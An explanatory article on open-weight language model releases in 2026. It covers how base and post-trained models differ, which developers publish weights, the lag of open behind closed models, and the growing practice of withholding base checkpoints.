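# Open-weight AI releases and the withholding of base models

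## What a base model is and what a release can contain

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. How a model responds to a given text depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some companies, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, put the weights online, where anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and train it further. Such a model is called open-weight, whatever its licence.

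Training has two broad parts. The developer first trains the model to predict text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text a user gives it. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, refuse some requests, reason step by step and use tools. Chatbot users normally use only the post-trained model. Open-weight releases have often included both models, but many now contain only the post-trained one.

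### The same prompt, before and after post-training

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) illustrates the difference with the base model GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a post-trained version of it. One of the published sample prompts was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same sort, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT started explaining that people went to the moon.

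GPT-3 was working as designed. A line like that prompt plausibly appears in lists of exercises or essay topics, where the most likely next line is another exercise. To get an explanation, a user had to write a prompt that an explanation would naturally continue, which took some skill. This difficulty was also a commercial problem, because customers were then paying for the base model. Fortune (2022) described the interface to GPT-3 as OpenAI's only commercial product and reported how hard it could be to get the text users wanted from it.

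A base model can also give the right answer and then fail to stop. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on post-training, shows the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The lecture calls this "a glorified autocomplete model", but adds that newer base models are more flexible because of their training data.

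OpenAI's 2022 recipe had three steps, and their descendants are still in use. People wrote example answers to customers' prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. People then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The people doing the ranking preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. (Parameters are the individual weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size.)

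### The stages of training, followed through Olmo 3

Most developers describe their training only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, documents the training of its Olmo models in full. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

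Building a language model begins with pretraining. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually did. Training minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The smaller Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens and the larger one on 5.5 trillion, from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. The model learns facts, grammar and Python without labels for any of them, because they help it predict the next token.

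Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the data. Ai2 trained on a further 100 billion tokens, less than two percent of the pretraining amount, with a high share of mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. To prepare the model for post-training, Ettinger and colleagues also included instructions with their answers and "thinking traces", which are worked-out chains of reasoning. A last short stage uses long documents, with 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger, to extend the input that the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000.

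This training produces the checkpoint Olmo 3 Base. It has had no post-training as an assistant, but its training data included plenty of text in which someone asks a question and someone answers. Base models stopped being distillations of the raw internet some years ago, which complicates every comparison between different developers' base models.

Ai2 then trained several models from the base. The two main lines are Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Each is trained in three stages.

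Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model trains on prompts paired with desired answers, and learns to predict those answers much as it learned to predict web pages. The answers include long reasoning traces for the Think line and many examples of calling outside software for the Instruct line.

The next stage is preference tuning, in which each prompt comes with two answers and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Ai2 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from these pairs and does not need the separate reward model used in OpenAI's recipe.

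In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, a correct answer is rewarded, and training makes similar answers more likely. Ai2 also included general chat, which a program can't check this way.

Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* gives scores after each stage of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which Ai2 added to the family in December 2025. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model scores 8.2 percent after SFT, 23.3 after preference tuning and 57.9 after RL. But its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, rises from 42.2 after SFT to 69.7 after preference tuning and then drops to 59.8 after RL, and its score on Ai2's safety tests is slightly lower after RL than after SFT. "Post-trained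 model" is therefore a fairly loose description, since it covers checkpoints that can differ a great deal even when they are only one stage apart.

Not every developer uses these stages in this order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does to several open models, lists the sequence for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 as SFT, RL, DPO, and a final alignment stage. It also covers a third line of Olmo 3, called RL-Zero, in which Ai2 applied RL to the base model without SFT.

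Most of the cost of training goes to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, with 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. They estimate the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per processor-hour. The nine days include repeated runs to find good settings, because the theory of post-training is less developed.

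Post-training's share of compute is growing. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its post-training used less than two percent of the compute and data of pretraining. After the first Olmo 3 release, Ai2 continued a single RL run for another 21 days on 224 processors. This extension of one stage of one model's post-training took roughly 113,000 processor-hours, or about 12 percent of what the main pretraining run had taken.

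### What a developer can publish

A developer with a finished model can release more than one file of weights, and can decide on each item separately. Olmo 3 is near one end of the range of possible releases. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026 as its first open-weight model, is a useful contrast.

Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many parallel sub-networks called experts. A router sends each token through 6 of 256 experts, and two more process every token. Developers of such models therefore report both the total number of parameters and the number used for any one token, called active parameters. Inkling has 975 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active parameters.

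| Item | What it is good for | Olmo 3 | Inkling at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Starting one's own post-training; studying the model before it became an assistant | Yes, both sizes | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Watching abilities appear during training | Yes, from every stage | No |
| Post-trained weights | Running or adapting a working assistant | Yes, several lines | Yes, in two number formats |
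| Training data | Tracing behaviour to its source; finding test questions that leaked into training | Yes, the mixes used and the larger pools behind them | A short general description |
| Training code | Repeating or changing the training | Yes | Recipes for fine-tuning |
| Technical report | Learning what the developer did and why | Long report, with training logs | Blog post and short model card |
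| Licence | Knowing what one may do with the files | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Even Ai2's release has a few gaps. Because of a fault in saving checkpoints, Ai2 could publish only the last few from the RL stage of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. But the differences between the two columns are much larger, especially for the data. The software developer Simon Willison read Inkling's training-data document the day after the release and found "almost nothing of interest in it": the company had used public internet content and some third-party datasets (Willison 2026, *Inkling*).

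Both models are open-weight, but only Olmo 3 is fully open, meaning that its developer, Ai2, has published the training data and training code as well as the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ai2, 2025) uses the term in this sense and also counts Stanford's Marin and the Swiss Apertus as fully open. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo, makes the same distinction but calls fully open models "open source", though people disagree about how that term should be used. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, he also points out that openness comes in degrees. He cites Nvidia, which publishes a good part of the training data for its Nemotron models but not all of it.

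A licence sets out what others may do with the released files. MIT and Apache 2.0, the common permissive licences, let anyone use, change, sell and pass them on. Other developers write their own terms. The licence of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million to sign a separate agreement, and Meta's Llama licences forbid certain uses. Lambert notes that much of this has never come before a court. Even a permissive licence covers only the files the developer uploaded. Inkling's licence is as permissive as Olmo's, but it gives nobody the right to a base model that stayed on the company's servers.

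### Two meanings of "base"

Thinking Machines Lab nonetheless presents Inkling as "a good open-weights base for customization" and advises customers on "picking the right base model to fine-tune". This usage is correct because "base" has two current meanings.

In research, a base model is the checkpoint before post-training, but in product talk the term means whatever model one starts from. Inkling is a base model only in the product sense, because Thinking Machines Lab had already post-trained it. The company used supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from other open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.5, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the model as suitable for conversation and instruction-following. A customer who fine-tunes Inkling is adjusting a model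 that already has a manner of answering, a style of reasoning and a set of refusals. Inkling could already be downloaded, so one user was apparently using the research sense when they soon asked on its download page, *Inkling*, "Would you opensource base model weights by any chance?"

Hugging Face, where most developers of open-weight models publish their files, uses the looser meaning of "base model" in its catalogue. Each model's page can include a "base_model" field, which records the model that someone fine-tuned, compressed or merged to make the new one. The example in the site's *Model Cards* documentation is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model. Sometimes the two meanings coincide, as on the page for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, where the parent listed is the real pre-assistant checkpoint. The field alone doesn't show which meaning applies, so searching the catalogue for "base models" doesn't reveal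 who has released one in the stricter sense.

The research meaning of "base model" is the relevant one for withholding, because a company can offer customers a model to build on while withholding the base model it started from.

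## Who publishes open weights at the end of 2026

By December 2026 more than a dozen organisations publish the weights of large language models. Most of the biggest, which have between one and three trillion parameters, are Chinese. The best-known American models remain closed. According to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced GPT, Claude and Gemini models on their own servers. OpenAI and Google also publish weaker open-weight families.

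Closed models still lead, but not by a wide margin. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines each model's results on many tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. On 1 September, the top four models on the index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

### The Chinese developers

On 30 November Hugging Face published its fall report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds 2026). Chinese models make up the majority of the site's most popular open models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report.

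The strongest of them comes from Moonshot AI, a start-up. Its Kimi K3, announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Simon Willison's *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model. The weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives its size only as "3T-class", or roughly three trillion parameters. When K3.1 Pro first became available in October, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each got 53.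 Willison wrote that no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had scored so highly relative to the frontier before.

Z.ai has published a new version of its GLM-5 model every two or three months. GLM-5 came out in February 2026, GLM-5.1 in April and GLM-5.2 in June. All three are about the same size, and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. GLM-5.3 followed on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models. But when GLM-5.2 came out, Z.ai's newest model for images, GLM-5V-Turbo, was closed.

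Alibaba's Qwen family covers a much wider range of sizes. The largest open Qwen3.5 model, released in February, has 397 billion parameters. In April Alibaba published Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion, and reported that it beat the larger model on all the major coding benchmarks. Alibaba kept its next flagship, Qwen 3.7 Max, closed in May, but decided in July to open Qwen 3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, drew the most attention. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's largest model, and Willison considers its size excellent for a reasonably powerful laptop. It received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise of any model on the site according to 凤凰网. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models from Qwen.

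DeepSeek released previews of two V4 models in April, the large Pro and the smaller Flash. It has since published updated versions with the date in the name, including a 304-billion-parameter Flash at the end of July and a 1.7-trillion-parameter Pro in August. V4.1 Flash followed in the autumn.

Several other Chinese companies publish models of comparable size. MiniMax's M3 has 428 billion parameters, and in July the company was working on a model with 2.7 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The delivery company Meituan publishes LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, publishes the MiMo models. Tencent released Hy3, with 295 billion parameters, in July and Hy4 Preview, with 770 billion, at the end of August.

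### The American and European developers

American companies published much smaller open models than Chinese companies for most of the year. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarises, in Chinese, a summer report from Hugging Face that compared the largest new open models from the two countries each month. From January to July, the largest Chinese model each month had at least 754 billion parameters. In five of those seven months, no original American model reached 130 billion. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. The restriction to original models matters because most American open models above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or converted for particular hardware.

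This changed in the autumn. Meta released an 816-billion-parameter model in October. In November Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters but 17 billion active, less than half as many as the first Inkling. On 1 December Amazon published Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters and 55 billion active. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models and chips, said Ergo was "not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models" but ahead of the best from a few months before, according to Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026).

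OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models that are clearly less capable than their own best products. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, in versions of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, two days before it launched the closed GPT-5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, the larger gpt-oss scores about 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. That gap of about nine points is slightly wider than the average gap between the best open and closed models in mid-2026, which was eight points. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, includes a model with 31 billion parameters.

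Nvidia followed Nemotron 3 Ultra with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which users had downloaded 2.44 million times by the end of November. Ai2's fully open Olmo models have up to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial flagships.

The largest European release is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It has a trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, comes from a public consortium that trained it on public supercomputers.

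### Meta's two reversals

Meta did more than any other American company to popularise open-weight models, then stopped releasing them and resumed within months. It launched Llama in February 2023. Outside developers downloaded and modified the models, and Meta gained influence over what they built, though competitors earned more by selling access to closed models.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Critics panned it, and Meta later admitted that some of its published benchmark scores came from specialised versions it had never released, as Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) recounts. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

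The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. It was less accessible than the closed models of Meta's competitors, because most outsiders could use it only in Meta's own apps. A few selected partners could send it requests from their own software through an API. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing for American open models. He wrote that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States should respond to Chinese open models by making better ones instead of restricting access to them. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, which it had trained on the outputs of the closed Muse Spark. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time. Nolan suggests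 that Meta also needed to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Meta released the large model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta gave the open version additional safety post-training, so it differs somewhat from the model the company had been serving itself. Less than seven weeks later, Ergo replaced it as the most capable American open model.

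Meta's course shows that a developer's past releases are little guarantee of whether its next model will be open. In the same year, Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max closed but released those of Qwen 3.8 Max. Both companies' earlier open models stayed available because a company can't take back files that others have already downloaded.

### Why a company gives its weights away

Training a large model is expensive, and once its weights are public, anyone with the hardware can run it without buying access from the developer. Companies that publish weights expect to earn the money back in other ways, which depend on what else they sell.

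Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. If the weights are public, other companies can run the model on processors that Moonshot could not have bought. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says that publishing weights can "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in".

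On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to different hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At least at first, then, the hosts were adding capacity without undercutting the developer. K3's licence requires the larger hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

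Moonshot also still sells access to its models. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million after it released Kimi K2.5, an earlier open model, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). This shows that publishing weights need not ruin a company's paid service, though it doesn't prove that openness brought in the customers.

Amazon designs chips and rents out computing power, so a chip shortage can't be its reason for publishing open weights. It sells Ergo through its cloud service Bedrock, where the model runs on Amazon's Trainium3 processors at more than 400 tokens per second, or 2,200 in a limited preview on a newer chip. Customers may download Ergo and run it elsewhere, but the fastest version is on Amazon's hardware. Nvidia and AMD also have an interest in promoting their hardware. Each published more than 200 model repositories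 in the first seven months of 2026, and no other company published as many. Many of these models are optimised for the publisher's own chips, and Hugging Face regards them partly as a way to show off the hardware. AMD's very large uploads were all conversions of other developers' models.

Thinking Machines Lab sells customization through Tinker, a service that customers use to fine-tune Inkling and other models on their own data. Because the weights are open, customers can download a fine-tuned model and take it elsewhere, which makes the service easier to commit to. Alibaba's strategy is broader. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Qwen as an "ecosystem and infrastructure strategy", in which Alibaba steadily supplies models in many sizes for other people to build with. Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, where some of those people will presumably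 run what they build.

Most of this business depends on the post-trained model. Hosting companies and cloud customers want a model that answers questions and writes code, and they don't need the base checkpoint it was trained from.

Rivalry between the United States and China also encourages open releases. In July Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at an AI conference in Shanghai. The technology analyst Ben Thompson speculated that a speech by Xi may have influenced Alibaba's decision to open Qwen 3.8 Max. In the United States, Zuckerberg presents Meta's models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot. DeSantis says Amazon's customers asked for a competitive open model "from a partner they trust" because they worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply.

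These statements come amid rising demand for open-weight models. The data company Databricks runs a gateway through which its customers send requests to different models, and open-weight models' share of that traffic rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November. If companies are going to use open models anyway, an American developer that publishes none leaves that market to others, and Chan thinks the leading American laboratories would be wrong to give up on it. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

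### Hosted first, weights later

Many developers now launch a model on their own service and publish the weights afterwards.

| Model (2026) | First available as a service | Weights public | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June, to subscribers | 16 June | 3 days | Willison |
| Kimi K3 | 17 July | 27 July | 10 days | Scientific American; Willison |
| Mistral Large 4 | Early October, as a preview | By 29 October | About 3 weeks | Stanciuc |
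| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 4 November, as promised | 12 days | Willison |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | Planned for the following week | About a week | Thinking Machines Lab |

The delay gives the developer a short monopoly while interest in the model is highest. It can also give the developer time to improve or test the model. Mistral spent its three weeks on further reinforcement learning, guided by customer feedback. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work in a command-line terminal, rose from 28 percent to 41 percent, so people who downloaded Mistral Large 4 at the end of October got a better model than customers had tried at the start of the month. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the company planned to use its week for outside safety testing.

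A model that its developer describes as open-weight is often available only as a service, like Claude, for its first few days or weeks. Moonshot announced a date for publishing the weights of both its models and kept to it. When DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro appeared as a paid service on 12 August, Willison could find no announcement page and couldn't confirm whether DeepSeek would publish the weights, which were later posted on Hugging Face. Amazon offered Ergo both on Bedrock and as a download at launch.

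### How far open weights trail

The usual way to measure the gap is in time. On 3 December Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, published a calculation of this kind, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed to compare models over several years on one scale. For an open-weight model with score s, the lag on day d is

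lag(d) = d − (the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored s or more).

The best open model was about three months behind the closed ones, and the best American open model was about six months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open model out, the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Ergo's release and 177 days before Raschka's calculation.

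The 64-day lag includes 12 days in which K3.1 Pro was available only as a service. Measured to the model's first appearance on 23 October, the lag is 52 days. Part of the gap therefore comes from Moonshot's choice of when to publish the weights, and would exist even if its training were as good as anyone's.

Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The lag at release depends a good deal on whether a closed competitor had just published something.

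A lag in days is also a poor measure of how much better the leading closed model is. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used a similar method in June. It found that GLM-5.2 had scored 51 points on the Intelligence Index, matching the level GPT-5.4 reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Raschka also counts only public models, so a laboratory may have reached a given score privately well before the date he uses.

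Epoch AI's general estimate, from May 2026, is that open models lag closed ones by four months, averaged over every day from January to late May. For each day, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Since the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. The closed model counts as significantly better unless the open model scores higher in at least five percent of these samples.

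A stricter test, closer to Raschka's, requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, and gives an average lag of six months. Epoch AI's two numbers come from the same data, so a two-month difference between published estimates may be due only to how they define catching up. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI's newest figures cover particular skills and show larger gaps. Its *Open-weight models* lists a result from 16 October that puts open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 the best of them. A September result put them about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months on its own cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's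 *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

Hugging Face's fall report puts the gap between open and closed models at two to five months for general ability, but the gap varies widely between individual tests. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved 69 percent of the tasks, compared with 70 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 74 percent for the leading model. GLM-5.3 cost less than a third as much per task as Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13 percent, while most of the open models scored below 10 percent. An average weighted towards coding tasks, on which open models do well,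 can hide a gap of that size.

The choice of tests may also make open models look better in another way. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers can't see. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI mentions the same pattern and suggests that developers of open models may tune them more heavily for public benchmarks. It thinks its own estimate of four months may understate the gap, both for this reason and because the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models. Three months is a fair estimate of how far the best open model trails on broad public benchmarks in December 2026, but the evidence suggests a gap of six months or more for cybersecurity, scientific work or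 questions that nobody could train for.

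## Which releases include a base model

Some developers still publish base models, but most of those behind the largest open-weight models now withhold them. Of 19 prominent models released between July 2023 and October 2026, 11 came with base weights. The four newest, which have between 816 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, did not. DeepSeek is the main developer still releasing base models at that scale.

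Counting withheld base models takes care because developers rarely announce them. Usually the download page doesn't list a base model, which can mean different things. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K3 and published only the finished model, so nobody outside the company has its base. Meta's Llama 3.3 also came without a base model, but Meta had made it by post-training a base that was already public. Alibaba published base weights for most sizes of Qwen3, but not for the most capable ones.

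### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.3

Closed companies once let customers use base models too. OpenAI sold access to the GPT-3 base model and later offered code-davinci-002, a base model trained on both code and ordinary text. *Getting Started with Base Models*, an online guide, lists code-davinci-002 among good base models but notes that OpenAI has withdrawn it. It also lists gpt-4-base, the version of GPT-4 from before post-training, which OpenAI opened only to selected researchers. OpenAI kept the weights of both models, so it could end access at any time.

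Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in three sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, each as a downloadable base model and chat model. It did the same with Llama 3 in April 2024 and with Llama 3.1 that July, whose largest size had 405 billion parameters. Some hosting companies offered the 405-billion-parameter base model as a service for people who wanted plain text continuation.

In March 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI released only the base model of Grok-1. The model has 314 billion parameters, and the checkpoint comes from the end of pretraining, so anyone who wanted a chatbot had to do the post-training themselves.

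A month later, Microsoft took the opposite course and released Phi-3, a family of small models, without the base models. In *Base model*, a discussion on the download page, mrfakename asked whether the company planned to publish the version without instruction training. A Microsoft employee replied that base models were "not expected to be released", at least in the following weeks, and closed the discussion. Another user wanted the base model to adapt it to other languages. A third complained that the only alternative was to train a new instruction model on top of the existing one. mrfakename asked for a reason and got no answer there, though most developers have said even less about their unreleased base models.

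In December 2024, Meta published only the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry notes that the base has no page on Hugging Face. In *Base Model?*, User8213 asked where the base was and was told that Llama 3.3 uses the 70-billion-parameter base of Llama 3.1. Meta's model cards are consistent with this, since they give the same knowledge cutoff and the same 39.3 million processor-hours of training for both generations. Someone searching by version number would count Llama 3.3 as a withheld base, although anyone could already download the checkpoint it started from. Meta published base weights again with Llama 4 in April 2025.

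### Qwen3, gpt-oss and Kimi K2

Alibaba was the first of the big Chinese developers in the table to withhold the base of its largest open model. It had published the base of Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model of the previous generation. KrASIA's *Alibaba’s Qwen3 models go open source* reports that Qwen3 followed on 29 April 2025 with eight models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters. The other six, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion, are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Alibaba published the base weights of six of the eight, including the 8-billion-parameter model, but withheld those of the 235-billion and 32-billion models, the largest of each kind.

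On the download page for Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, a user pointed out that Alibaba had tested the larger of these bases and published its benchmark scores. The user wanted the weights to reproduce those scores and to check scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training. They also wanted to fine-tune the model for fiction, which is very different from the mathematics and code that post-training concentrates on. The reply was "Patience, young Padawan". On the page for Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model, users asked whether the omission was an oversight. One group eventually gave the finished model more pretraining, hoping to recover something like a base.

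The missing checkpoint also limited other developers' comparisons. In July 2025, Moonshot AI tested its base model against other openly available ones. It had to use the older Qwen2.5-72B because the base model of Qwen3-235B was not available, according to a note under the results in *Kimi K2 Base*.

Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, in September 2025. According to the model card, its base model outperformed that of Qwen3-32B at a tenth of the training cost. In *No base model*, ricardo-rei asked whether Alibaba would release the new base model, and another user searched the collection but didn't find it. The Qwen3-32B base model was also missing, so nobody outside Alibaba could test either of the models being compared.

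OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 without a base model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presents two reasoning models, and the download instructions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* cover only those. According to Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, they were the company's first open language models since GPT-2. GPT-2, released in 2019, was a base model because OpenAI had not yet started training its models to follow instructions. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry wrongly lists base weights as available under the Apache 2.0 licence, even though it gives the name of the base model as "undefined".

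Moonshot was more generous than either company that summer. In July 2025 it released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 as both a base model and an instruction-trained one. It updated the instruction-trained version in September and added a reasoning model, K2 Thinking, in November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), the collection that holds all four models, includes only one base model, the July release. K2 Thinking was probably made by further post-training that base, in which case Moonshot had no new base model to withhold. Few people were using the base by mid-November, when the collection showed 4,700 downloads for it and 220,000 for K2 Thinking.

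### The large models of 2026

For Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, Moonshot continued pretraining K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). That is nearly three times the data Ai2 used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Anyone can download the K2 base, but K2.5's post-training began from a very different checkpoint.

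Kimi K3 has no public base model. It has a new architecture and nearly three times as many parameters as K2, so it can't be K2 with more training. A few days before the release on 27 July, Moonshot AI's countdown page, *Kimi K3* (2026), listed a single planned download. In the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot promises "the full Kimi K3 model weights" but doesn't mention a base model. The published model always reasons before it answers. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, Moonshot also trained it to work with weights stored in a compact four-bit format, so the number format of the published files dates from post-training.

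Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, repeats the pattern of Qwen3. It comes in eight sizes, from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#19)*, wrote that some were "even with base models", which suggests that a base model had become a pleasant surprise. Base models are available for the sizes with 0.8 billion, 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. The page for the largest model describes its files as the post-trained version, and no base checkpoint has been found for it.

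Alibaba seems to withhold the bases of its more capable models, which are usually but not always the largest. The 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model has a public base, but according to users the smaller, dense 27-billion model does not. In the Qwen3 generation, the 30-billion mixture-of-experts model had a public base and the dense 32-billion model did not. Both mixture-of-experts models use only about three billion parameters per token, roughly a tenth of what their dense counterparts use, and are generally weaker.

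Neither of the next two generations adds a base model that is easy to find. The Qwen3.6 collection contains two post-trained models, each in two number formats. They are the same sizes as two Qwen3.5 models, so Alibaba may have post-trained the earlier bases again. If so, the base of the 35-billion-parameter model is already public under its Qwen3.5 name, but the base of the 27-billion-parameter model has never been released.

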